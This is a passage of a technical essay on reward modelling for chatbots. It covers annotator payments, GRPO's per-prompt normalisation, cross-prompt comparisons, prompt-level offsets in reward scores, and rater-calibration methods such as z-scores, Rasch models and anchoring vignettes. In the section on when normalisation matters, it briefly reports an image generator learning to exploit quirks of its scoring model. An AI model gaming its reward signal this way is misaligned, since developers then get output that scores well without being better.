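The annotators said what they would pay but did not pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that people's stated and real payments are not very different. Exaggeration would distort the comparison only if it were uneven, because doubling every payment changes only the common unit. For example, an annotator might claim that she would pay $20 for correct medical information because it sounds like the responsible answer, but report honestly that she would pay 10 cents for a better rhyme.

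The amount people will pay can also depend only weakly on quantity. Hsee's students each saw one serving of ice cream, and those who saw the smaller serving would pay more. An annotator who prices one improvement at a time may likewise react to how complete a response looks. If an error that could harm a thousand people gets about the same price as one that could harm ten, the payments will understate the most important differences.

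People also convert their feelings into dollars in very different ways, as the studies of legal awards found. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which puts someone who thinks in cents on the same scale as someone who thinks in tens of dollars. But this works only if the annotators judged similar prompts. If one had mostly medical questions and another mostly rhymes, the division would make a typical medical correction worth the same as a typical correction to a rhyme.

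The small number of annotators adds to these doubts. Only one person priced each training example, and agreement was about 67% on a small set that several people judged. Some annotators used a different unit, valuing each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines both kinds of answer. Finally, annotators were asked what a response was worth to them. A healthy student may not put much value on a warning about liver disease that would matter a great deal to the person who asked.

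### Dividing by each prompt's spread

Even if a reward model scored every prompt in a common unit, the popular training method GRPO would remove that unit by standardising scores within each prompt. Subtracting the prompt's average preserves the differences between scores, but dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own unit.

The effect is clearest with two responses per prompt. In the first column of the table above, the correct dose scores 5 points higher than the wrong one, and the better rhyme scores 1 point higher than the worse one. GRPO turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so only the sign of the difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The chatbot then learns from the kind of information that Whitfill and Slocum proved insufficient, even though the reward model supplied more.

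Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, but the typical gap is still the same on every prompt. Economists sometimes rescale people's welfare in a similar way to give each person the same influence on a decision. That can be a reasonable way to treat people fairly, but fairness doesn't require giving prompts equal influence, and a developer may have good reason to care more about some prompts than others.

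When the scores come from choices, rescaling each prompt's scores can correct for differences in annotator noise. If annotators are four times as noisy on medical prompts, the fitted gaps there are four times too small, and rescaling would undo the error. But it would also erase any real difference in importance, and the developer can't tell from the scores alone which of the two is being removed.

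Most research on this step concerns mathematics, where a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, where nearly all responses earn the same reward and the standard deviation is small. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and another based on response length. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter in the paper's experiments, but it is hard to tell which change was responsible because it makes both at once.

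Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the trade-off exactly. If a chatbot solves a problem with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). With large groups, dividing by this amount means that training no longer maximises the average of *p* but the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad \text{whose slope is } \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

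The slope is the value placed on a small improvement. It is 2 for a problem the chatbot solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. Raising a success rate from 95% to 96% therefore counts more than twice as much as raising one from 50% to 51%.

This can change which chatbot counts as better. Suppose one chatbot solves one problem 98% of the time and another problem 50% of the time, while a second chatbot solves each problem 76% of the time. The second has the higher average success rate, 76% against 74%, but the first scores higher on the objective with the division, 2.21 against 2.12.

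Bay and Yearick estimated the effect for 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. Problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 24.7% of the total training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, a more realistic size, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%. The extra weight also had a benefit in that simulation, where the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems rose to 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

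### When does the division matter in practice?

Dividing by the standard deviation does the clearest harm when all the responses to a prompt have nearly the same score. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) studied image generators trained on rewards from a learned scoring model. Similar images often got almost identical scores, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turned small differences into large ones, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". The image generator then learned to exploit quirks of the scoring model. Two equally good rhymes with scores of 3.01 and 3.00 would have the same problem.

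The distortion is subtler in forecasting. The reward for predicting a chance event depends on both the forecast and the outcome. Rewards in a group may be more spread out after one outcome than after the other, so the division can give the two outcomes unequal weight. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfident forecasts to this bias. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites another case, in which rewards included terms besides correctness and removing the division could prevent training from collapsing.

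In ordinary mathematics training, the choice often makes little difference. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the division destabilised training on easy problems, where most responses soon earned the same reward, but had little effect on hard ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared three versions on an 8-billion-parameter model: dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, and not dividing. All three performed similarly. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the division speeds up learning by adjusting the size of each step. In the paper's own tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the versions were statistically indistinguishable.

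These results provide little evidence about rhymes and medical answers. Every mathematics problem in such experiments has the same reward for a correct answer, so the division only shifts effort between easy and hard problems. When the rewards come from human judgments of quality, the division can also give a trivial improvement the same weight as a vital one, and average accuracy on mathematics tests would not show that the difference had been lost.

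Subtracting each prompt's average but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this. It keeps training steps to a manageable size, and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* found it more robust than dividing prompt by prompt. It also gives each prompt its own zero and all the prompts in the batch the same unit, as adding up scores requires. But it keeps the reward model's unit, so if that unit is annotators' noise, training will still most strongly favor the improvements that people find easiest to see.

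## Does information across prompts improve reward models?

Besides choices between responses to the same prompt, a developer could give a reward model choices between responses to different prompts, or ratings that show how good each prompt's responses are on average. Cross-prompt choices have produced better reward models in simulations, but not yet with human annotators. Average ratings have helped reward models filter mixed data, at least when success is measured by human ratings.

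### Why comparing across prompts might be easier

Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as one chatbot's responses to the same prompt often are. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because some prompts get better responses than others. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that comparing responses across prompts should give more accurate labels.

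They prove that cross-prompt labels are, on average, at least as accurate as same-prompt ones under two assumptions. The first is that every response has a true quality, and an annotator's chance of picking the better of two responses depends only on the gap in quality between them. That chance starts at 50% or more and grows with the gap, but each extra point of quality adds less than the one before. The second is that the quality of responses to each prompt follows a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and spread.

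The proof handles the means and the spreads separately. If two prompts have different means, large gaps between them are more common, which can only help. For the spreads, suppose the standard deviation of quality is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. Gaps within the two prompts have standard deviations of 1.4 and 4.2, an average of 2.8, while gaps between them have a standard deviation of 3.2, so mixing the prompts produces larger gaps on average. Mixing also avoids the first prompt's very small gaps, which reduce accuracy more than the second prompt's very large gaps increase it.

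Sun and colleagues state the theorem for any symmetric distribution with a single peak. But their proof assumes that the difference between two random draws has the same shape as a single draw, which holds for the normal distribution but not for many others.

The most accurate labels aren't necessarily the most useful, because labels from easy choices give little information about the size of the gap in quality. In the same paper, the bound on the error in an estimated gap contains the factor 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is close to the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The factor is 4 when annotators split evenly and about 101 when 99% agree, so Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. A developer has to balance this against the gain in accuracy from easier choices.

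### How much sensitivity can annotators lose?

The theorem assumes that only the size of the gap matters, so an annotator must be as good at noticing a one-point difference between a rhyme and a medical answer as between two rhymes. To support the idea that small gaps are hard to judge, Sun and colleagues cite psychological experiments on tones and lines, including those of Stewart and of Guest. But in each of those experiments, people judged only one kind of thing. When Stewart and Chater mixed pure tones with hisses, listeners became less accurate after a change from one to the other.

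Their formula for normally distributed quality shows how large a loss would cancel the benefit. Let β be the annotator's sensitivity, so that a gap of Δ gives a correct label with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−βΔ)). If quality has a variance of σ² within prompts and τ² between them, the accuracy of same-prompt labels depends only on β²σ², and the accuracy of cross-prompt labels depends in the same way on β²(σ² + τ²). Now let sensitivity fall to β′ when the prompts differ. The two kinds of label are equally accurate when

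$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} = \sqrt{1-\text{between-prompt share}}$$

The table applies this to three values of the share, with β²σ² = 1.

| Between-prompt share of true quality | Accuracy within prompts | Accuracy across prompts, same sensitivity | Fall in sensitivity that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 1% |
| 0.26 | 72.5% | 74.8% | 14% |
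| 0.50 | 72.5% | 77.8% | 29% |

Sun and colleagues give accuracies of 67.5% and 72.5% where the table has 72.5% and 77.8%, but their figures don't match their own formula. The break-even points in the last column are the same either way.

The first two shares in the table come from the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer. Adjusted for noise, HelpSteer's share is between 0.32 and 0.55, so sensitivity could fall by 18% to 33% before the gain disappeared. If HelpSteer2's share is right, almost any loss of sensitivity would make cross-prompt labels less accurate than same-prompt labels. Viewers were nearly as consistent when they compared images of different scenes, but they were judging only one kind of damage.

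Besides being less sensitive, annotators may also judge each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. In the last row, half of the variation in quality lies between prompts. If annotators ignored that half, only about 65% of their cross-prompt labels would match true quality, compared with 72.5% for same-prompt labels, and they could not exceed 75% even if they were perfectly consistent. A reward model could still learn from such labels which responses are good for their prompt, but not how quality differs between prompts.

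### What happened in simulations

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested cross-prompt comparisons using existing reward models, which they call "golden", instead of human annotators. The golden model scored both responses, and the researchers then added random errors, which were more likely when the scores were close.

The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, each with more than 41,000 training prompts. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each wrote the responses. The researchers trained small reward models on 40,000 labels. In one condition, each label compared two responses to the same prompt, and in the other, it compared two randomly chosen responses, usually to different prompts.

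In the evaluation, each reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the golden model scored the picks. Overall, the reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked higher-scoring responses.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and used the golden scores to choose which two to compare. When they used the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding cross-prompt labels helped a lot. When they used the best and worst responses, cross-prompt labels helped much less. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt differed in score about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary same-prompt data may often contain too many pairs of similar quality.

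Each test was a choice among responses to one prompt, so prompt offsets could not affect the result. The reward models must therefore have learned more about what makes a response good from the cross-prompt labels. These tests do not show whether the models also learned to correctly compare responses to different prompts, such as a rhyme and a medical answer.

The researchers also trained simpler models that predict whether a response will win without seeing its opponent. Cross-prompt data has a particular advantage for training these models. In same-prompt data, a dangerous medical answer can win because the other answer is even worse. In cross-prompt data, opponents are drawn at random from all prompts, so every response faces the same competition, and its chance of winning is evidence of its quality relative to the whole pool.

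The simulations can't test the theorem's main assumption, because the simulated annotators were designed to be equally sensitive within and across prompts. The simulations also leave out the difficulty of deciding what "better" means for unlike responses, since the golden model had already scored both.

Sun and colleagues don't explain how the golden models that produced those scores were trained. If the models learned from same-prompt choices, as most reward models do, their training did not directly determine their offsets. Some cross-prompt labels may therefore reflect incidental effects of training rather than differences in quality.

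Golden models' scores may also differ more between prompts than human ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found between-prompt shares of 0.34 to 0.64 in six reward models' scores for HelpSteer2 responses, compared with about zero in human ratings of the same responses. That study used different models and a different dataset, but if the golden models behaved similarly, the experiments with simulated annotators had much more to gain from cross-prompt comparisons than experiments with human annotators would.

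### Training on each prompt's average rating

A developer who already has absolute ratings can add information about prompts without collecting cross-prompt comparisons. One part of the squared error in a reward model's scores comes from the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and the other comes from the prompt's average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the second part contributes by training three versions of the same model. The first was trained to match each prompt's true average rating, the second to match the average from a random other prompt, and the third learned only from the gaps.

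They trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, using five random seeds at each of two model sizes. Each model then scored 4,492 responses to 1,123 other prompts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30%. The table shows the average human helpfulness rating (0 to 4) of the kept responses and how often each model correctly ordered two responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Kept responses, 1.7 billion parameters | Correct order within prompts | Kept responses, 0.6 billion parameters | Correct order within prompts |
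|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled averages | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| Gaps only | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Keeping 30% of responses at random would give an average of 2.85, and keeping the responses that people rated highest would give 3.81. The larger model therefore captured about 52% of the possible improvement with true averages and 39% with gaps only. The version with true averages beat the other two for every seed at both sizes.

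The gap-only models were the best at ordering responses within a prompt but kept worse responses than the models with true averages. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on same-prompt comparisons would have picked the wrong one for filtering.

The gain also shows that a model can partly predict from the text how prompts' average ratings differ. Chance differences in annotators' strictness can't explain this, because a model can't predict who will rate a new prompt, but habits that most annotators share could explain it, such as rating summaries generously and mathematics strictly. The same annotators rated the training and test data, so a model that learned their habits would do well whether or not those habits reflected quality.

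More surprisingly, averages also helped when the models were trained on HelpSteer2, where almost none of the variation lies between prompts. The researchers trained the models on 6,667 pairs and tested them on HelpSteer's validation set. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on true averages kept responses rated 0.08 points higher than those kept by the model trained on shuffled averages, 0.06 higher than those kept by the model trained only on gaps, and 0.18 higher than those kept by a Bradley-Terry model.

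Even when the share is low, the averages are useful because they describe the particular responses in a pair. Suppose both responses to one prompt get a 4 and both responses to another get a 1. Both gaps are zero, so a model that learns only from gaps gets the same information from each pair. Training on the averages as well shows the model that the first two responses are good and the last two are poor. This helps it learn what good and bad responses look like, even if neither prompt would generally get better responses than the other.

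Some of the gain in this second experiment may come from better ranking of responses to the same prompt, since the model with true averages was also the best at that. But when each model picked the best of four responses to a prompt, its lead over the Bradley-Terry model was only about 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the 0.18-point lead must therefore come from choosing better between prompts.

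### What happens when the averages are removed?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested reward models that were already in use. They used two small chatbots to generate twelve extra responses to each prompt, averaged the reward model's scores for those responses, and subtracted that average from the scores of the responses they wanted to filter. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank against each other. If the differences between prompts in these averages were meaningless, removing them should have improved the selection, or at least not made it worse.

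Subtracting the prompt averages made the selection worse. On 378 HelpSteer prompts, selecting responses by the raw scores of six reward models gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. The subtraction lowered these ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, it replaced half of the selected responses, and the average rating of that half fell from 3.31 to 2.65. Two Claude models used as judges also selected worse responses after the subtraction.

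HelpSteer's ratings could be biased towards certain kinds of prompt, so it helps that the researchers repeated the test with more objective criteria. One was whether a response followed checkable instructions, such as a word limit. For all six models, removing the averages lowered the share of compliant responses among those selected by 6 to 11 percentage points. Another criterion was how much of a news article's key content a summary covered. Selection got clearly worse for four models, and the changes for the other two were small enough to be due to chance.

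Part of the loss comes from noise in the subtracted average, which covers only a few responses. In a related test, the researchers subtracted the average of one, two or three other HelpSteer responses to the same prompt, and the loss shrank as they used more. They estimate that a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points would remain even with unlimited responses, although the estimate assumes the noise affects selection in a simple way.

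Most of the possible improvement also lay between prompts. If the developer knew the human ratings perfectly, she could raise the average by another 0.36 to 0.48 points just by changing how many responses she kept from each prompt, while still following the reward model's order within it. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06. Some of this improvement is unattainable because the ratings contain unpredictable noise. The researchers tried to achieve some of it by giving the prompt averages more or less weight, but none of their corrections clearly beat the raw scores.

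### How can untrained offsets be useful?

Adding the same number to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well it predicts choices between responses to that prompt, so training on such choices doesn't determine each prompt's average score. These averages were evidently still useful, because the three reward models trained on such choices lost 0.15 to 0.33 points when the researchers removed them. The three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15 points.

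A simple reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores a response by adding up weighted features, such as whether the answer is correct and whether the prompt is about medicine:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

The difference between two responses to the same prompt is then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_k w_k\,[f_k(x,y_1) - f_k(x,y_2)]$$

Comparisons often pair a correct answer with an incorrect one on the same prompt, so the model can learn the weight for correctness and apply it to other prompts, which makes its offsets informative. The model can't learn a weight for "the prompt is about medicine" from these comparisons, because that feature has the same value for both responses and always cancels.

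Even a weight learned within prompts can distort comparisons across them. If annotators tend to prefer the longer of two responses, the model may learn to reward length and then score an essay above a correct one-word answer. Length bias doesn't seem to be the main cause of the high between-prompt shares, which fell by at most 0.05 for the six reward models when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted for length.

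They tested whether the scores identify prompts with better responses. Across HelpSteer prompts, a reward model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores therefore identify prompts with good responses only when the model is given the actual request, presumably because the scores depend on whether the responses do what the user asked.

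The models' scores still clustered by prompt after the replacement. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share was 0.44 to 0.59, about as high as with the real prompts. Responses to one prompt share a subject and often a format, so a model can give them similar scores without access to the request. A real reward model's offsets therefore mix useful judgments about whether responses meet their requests with effects of subject or style that may be unrelated to quality.

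In one comparison, all 17 reward models and judges gave lower average scores to responses to longer single-turn prompts, and the difference was clear for 15 of them. People rated responses to long and short prompts as almost equally helpful. The models may have an unwarranted bias against long prompts, or responses to demanding requests may actually be worse and people make allowances for the difficulty. Human ratings that depend on the prompt can't settle which explanation is right.

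### Does better filtering produce a better chatbot?

A better selection of responses is useful only if it improves the chatbot trained on it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one pool of training data twice, once by raw scores and once by scores with the prompt averages removed, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot on each selection. The selections shared only 30% of their combined responses, but two AI judges found no clear difference between the chatbots.

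This is weak evidence that filtering doesn't matter, because neither chatbot clearly beat the original, winning only 50% to 51% of comparisons with it. The judges were also unreliable. When the two responses were swapped, one judge gave a consistent answer on only 22% to 27% of prompts and the other on 8% to 12%. A test in which training made a visible difference might give a different result.

### Learning from responses one at a time

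Some training methods do not rely only on same-prompt pairs. Sun and colleagues describe two that train a chatbot without a separate reward model. KTO learns from individual responses and is inspired by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses. Relative Preference Optimization compares responses to the same prompt and to similar prompts, and weights the comparisons by how similar the texts are.

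Neither method guarantees a common scale. If users approve of a decent rhyme but reject a medical answer that omits a warning, a method that learns from individual responses will learn different standards for the two. Comparing responses to similar prompts could show which of two rhymes for different occasions is better, but it provides little direct information about how rhymes compare with medical answers.

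Chatbot users also judge responses without being asked, for example by saying "thanks" or pointing out an error. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used such reactions to train a reward model. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They used a language model to sort follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction, then discarded those still neutral after further processing. This left 186,000 responses, rated from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

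Their reward model estimates the chance that a user's satisfaction exceeds each of the first three levels. The score is 1 plus the sum of these chances, so chances of 90%, 60% and 10% give 2.6. Training uses only the order of the levels, but the final score is an average of their numbers, which treats moving from 1 to 2 as equal to moving from 3 to 4.

To test whether the scores are comparable between prompts, Peng and colleagues used 948 responses from other conversations, each labelled as having positive or negative feedback. They measured how often a positive response scored higher than a negative one. The two responses usually answer different prompts, so a reward model with misleading offsets between prompts should do badly. Their model did much better than several conventional reward models trained on pairs of responses.

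The comparison favours their model, however, because the test labels came from the same source as its training data and nearly the same process. Two of the researchers removed negative labels that seemed to reflect personal taste, which makes the labels cleaner but doesn't remove the advantage. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the larger version of the model on HelpSteer, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models. The model may be better at predicting user satisfaction but no better at predicting annotators' ratings.

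Peng and colleagues also used their model to train a chatbot, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. But each training step used the best and worst of eight responses to the same prompt, so this improvement can't have come from scores being comparable across prompts.

User satisfaction is also a questionable measure of quality. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels for this reason, a tiny fraction of the data. With the correction, the smaller version of their model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with only 28.5% without it. Users' reactions also can't reveal errors that the users miss. For example, someone may well thank a chatbot for a neatly formatted answer that gives twice the safe dose of paracetamol.

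## What can make judgments more comparable?

People who grade exams, judge translations or run surveys have long used several methods to correct for raters who use scales differently, and a developer could apply most of these to AI responses. The methods work better on differences between annotators than on differences between prompts, because two annotators can rate the same response, but the same response can't answer two unrelated prompts, such as a request for a rhyme and a question about paracetamol.

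### Standardising each annotator's scores

The simplest correction replaces each score with its distance from the annotator's own average, measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{annotator's mean}}{\text{annotator's standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a lenient annotator averages 80 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a harsh one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 90 from the first and a 70 from the second both convert to a z-score of 1, because each is one standard deviation above that annotator's average. WMT, an annual machine translation contest, has used these z-scores for its official rankings.

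Standardising each annotator's scores is safe only if the annotators saw similar mixes of items, as Knowles (2021) explains in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. One annotator may average higher than another because she is lenient or because she got better translations, and standardising removes the difference in either case.

Standardising each annotator's ratings can remove real differences in quality between the batches they rated. Suppose two annotators use the 0-to-4 scale in exactly the same way, but one gets responses that deserve 1, 2 and 3, and the other gets responses that deserve 2, 3 and 4. Standardising turns both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1, even though the second batch was one point better on average. A response that deserved a 3 now scores 1 if it was in the weaker batch and 0 if it was in the stronger one. If one annotator rated all the rhymes and the other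 all the medical answers, the two kinds would get the same average, however good or bad they were.

Knowles checked how much this matters by deleting the human translations from WMT's data for 2018 to 2020 and recalculating the z-scores. If standardising corrected only for the annotators, removing these translations would not change the order of the remaining systems. In one WMT format, people scored isolated sentences and nearly every batch included every system. The order changed in 4 of 21 rankings in that format. In the other format, people scored documents sentence by sentence, so a batch could fit only some of the systems, and the order changed in 18 of 25 rankings. Most of the changes were small, often two close systems trading places.

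A developer can keep differences between annotators from skewing a comparison of systems by giving each annotator the same mix of outputs. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) describes a procedure in which each annotator rates the same number of sentences from every translation system, and the researchers average the raw scores. A harsh annotator then lowers every system's average about equally. Individual scores still depend on who gave them, so this works for ranking systems but not for filtering a mixed dataset.

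Standardising also doesn't remove offsets between prompts. *ELQA* (2022) used z-scores for answers to questions about English and noted that the calculation ignores which question each answer belongs to. If an annotator is generous with rhymes and strict with medical answers, subtracting her overall average from every rating leaves that difference unchanged.

### Having everyone rate the same items

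A better way to learn how an annotator uses the scale is to have everyone rate a shared set of items. WMT did this in 2022 for six language pairs, with up to 100 sentences each. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) proposes calculating each annotator's mean and standard deviation on the shared set and using them to standardise that annotator's other scores. Because everyone rated the same translations, a difference between two annotators' averages on this set can't come from the translations.

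This assumes that people rate the shared set as they rate everything else, and that their scales differ only by a shift and a stretch. Knowles and Lo found that annotators used the scale fairly consistently from one batch to the next, but that the differences between annotators were more than a shift and a stretch. One annotator never scored below 52 out of 100, although most others gave some scores below 25. Another put almost every score at one of a few marks on the slider.

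The most extreme annotator gave 100 scores, all between 83 and 87. These scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so standardising turns a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. An annotator with a standard deviation of 20 would have to move the slider 26 points to have the same effect. If the first annotator's one-point differences are mostly slips of the mouse, standardising makes them look like large differences in quality.

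Annotators also disagreed about which translations were better. The rank correlation between two annotators' scores was typically 0.48 for English to Czech and only 0.14 for English to Chinese. Standardising scores can't fix this, because it doesn't change how each annotator ranks the translations.

*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used shared items for a problem closer to comparing prompts: whether a system translates better from Hindi or from Portuguese, when different people have to judge each language. All the judges knew English, so they also rated the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences for how closely their meanings matched. If the judges for one language averaged 3.2 on a set with an agreed average of 3.0, the researchers subtracted 0.2 from that language's scores.

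Before the correction, translation from Hindi ranked first of 14 languages with 4.94 out of 5, and translation from Portuguese ranked fifth with 4.61. Afterwards, Portuguese ranked second with 4.65 and Hindi third with 4.64. The researchers expected this order because the system had nearly seven times as much training text in Portuguese as in Hindi, and Portuguese is closer to English. Across both directions of translation, the correlation between the human scores and an automatic measure of quality rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that there are no true scores to check the corrected ones against.

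They also acknowledge that rating two English sentences is a different task from rating an English translation of a Hindi sentence. The correction assumes that people are equally strict in both. If the Hindi judges were strict with English pairs and lenient with Hindi-English ones, the correction would raise scores that were already too high.

### Separating quality from severity

Exam boards face a similar problem when each examiner marks only some of the scripts. Many use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the examiners together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI output. The model describes how likely annotator *j* is to give response *n* a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 on criterion *i*:

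$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here θₙ is the quality of the response and ρⱼ is the severity of the annotator. The difficulty δᵢ belongs to a criterion or task, such as accuracy or coherence, and is higher if good scores are hard to get. τⱼₖ is how reluctant the annotator is to give a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1. If δᵢ and τⱼₖ are zero and a response has a quality of 2, an annotator with a severity of 0 picks the higher of two neighbouring scores 88% of the time, while an annotator with a severity of 2 picks it half the time.

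As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences count. If two annotators rated no responses in common, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether one annotator was harsh or had a weak batch. Responses that both rate make it possible to separate these explanations. In this example, two annotators share two responses, and each also rates one alone.

| Response | Annotator A | Annotator B |
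|---|---|---|
| Common rhyme | 4 | 3 |
| Common medical answer | 3 | 2 |
| Another rhyme | 3 | not rated |
| Another medical answer | not rated | 3 |

B gave both of the responses they shared a point less than A did, so she seems to be one point harsher. Her 3 for the other medical answer then equals a 4 on A's scale, so that answer now ranks above the rhyme that A gave a 3. The Rasch model makes this adjustment in log-odds instead of points. Unlike standardising, this method works even if B's own batch was much better or worse than A's.

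The second common response checks whether the gap in strictness between A and B is the same for both prompts. If B had given the common medical answer a 3, as A did, she would be a point stricter than A about rhymes but no stricter about medicine. A model with one severity for each annotator would estimate the gap as half a point, which is wrong for both prompts.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the model on 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had collected from 15 trained people. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. Some raters were consistently more lenient or severe than others, and correcting for this changed the ranking of the systems considerably. Some of the change didn't come from the raters, because a system trained on human feedback had already moved from third place among the AI systems to second under a model without severity terms.

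The researchers fitted the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a version with all the systems in it. Each fit has its own zero, so the new ranking, which compares the systems' average quality, also assumes that the zeros match. The same person's estimated severity varied from system to system. Some of that variation is noise from small samples, but the model assumes that each person's severity is stable.

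*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of link. Nine AI models rated the hatefulness of social media comments using a ten-item questionnaire that thousands of people had already answered. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to the people's answers and the AI models' answers. To line up the two scales, they assumed that the item about a comment's sentiment was equally difficult on both.

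Once aligned this way, the items about disrespect and insults also fell in similar places on both scales. The items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the AI scale, so the AI models apparently agreed with them only when the evidence was stronger. If the researchers had used the genocide item as the link, it would have matched by construction and the milder items would have seemed out of place. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the spacing differed, which matters when comparing the sizes of improvements.

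*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings, in this case of summaries, and then examines how far the ratings are from the models' predictions. A developer could use the same check on prompts. If an annotator consistently rates medical answers lower than the model predicts and rhymes higher, a single severity value doesn't accurately describe her ratings of both.

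### Anchoring vignettes

In surveys, people often rate themselves, so no two of them rate the same thing. To make these ratings comparable, Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004 that each person rate herself and then use the same scale to rate several short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes. Researchers then use her position relative to the vignettes instead of the number she chose.

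King and colleagues used the method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did. But they also gave the fictional people higher ratings, and many rated themselves below a fictional person who had almost no influence. After the correction, Mexican respondents ranked higher than Chinese respondents.

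The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale the same way when she rates the vignettes as when she rates herself. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever the survey measures.

Researchers can test response consistency when an objective measure exists. King and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own eyesight with the results of an eye test, and found that using the vignettes brought the comparison between countries closer to the test results. In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues got less encouraging results for ratings of memory and mobility by older people in England. For both kinds of rating, the perceived gap between two vignettes depended on a person's age or education, which would not happen if everyone understood the vignettes alike. The researchers also rejected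 response consistency for mobility, but their two tests of it for memory produced different results.

For AI ratings, an annotator could place each response among a few fixed examples. If every annotator uses the same examples, this corrects for differences between annotators, much as a shared set of items does. To correct for differences between prompts, the developer would need one set of examples for rhymes and another for medical answers. Vignette equivalence would then require the middle example rhyme to be exactly as good as the middle example medical answer, which is the kind of thing the developer was trying to find out.

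### Why prompts are harder to link than annotators

The Rasch model shows why common items aren't enough. Suppose a developer adds a term *d*ₓ for the difficulty of prompt *x*, so that ratings depend on

$$\theta_n - d_x - \rho_j$$

If we add 5 to the quality of every response to the paracetamol prompt and 5 to that prompt's difficulty, the predicted ratings stay the same, so ratings can't determine the prompt offset, just as same-prompt choices couldn't. In the example with annotators A and B, we can tell from the responses both annotators rated that B is stricter than A, but not whether both mark medical answers more strictly than rhymes. The developer needs another kind of link, and there are three main candidates.

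People can directly compare responses to different prompts, such as a rhyme and a medical answer, just as viewers have compared videos of different scenes. This assumes that they apply the same idea of quality to both responses, rather than comparing how good each is for its kind.

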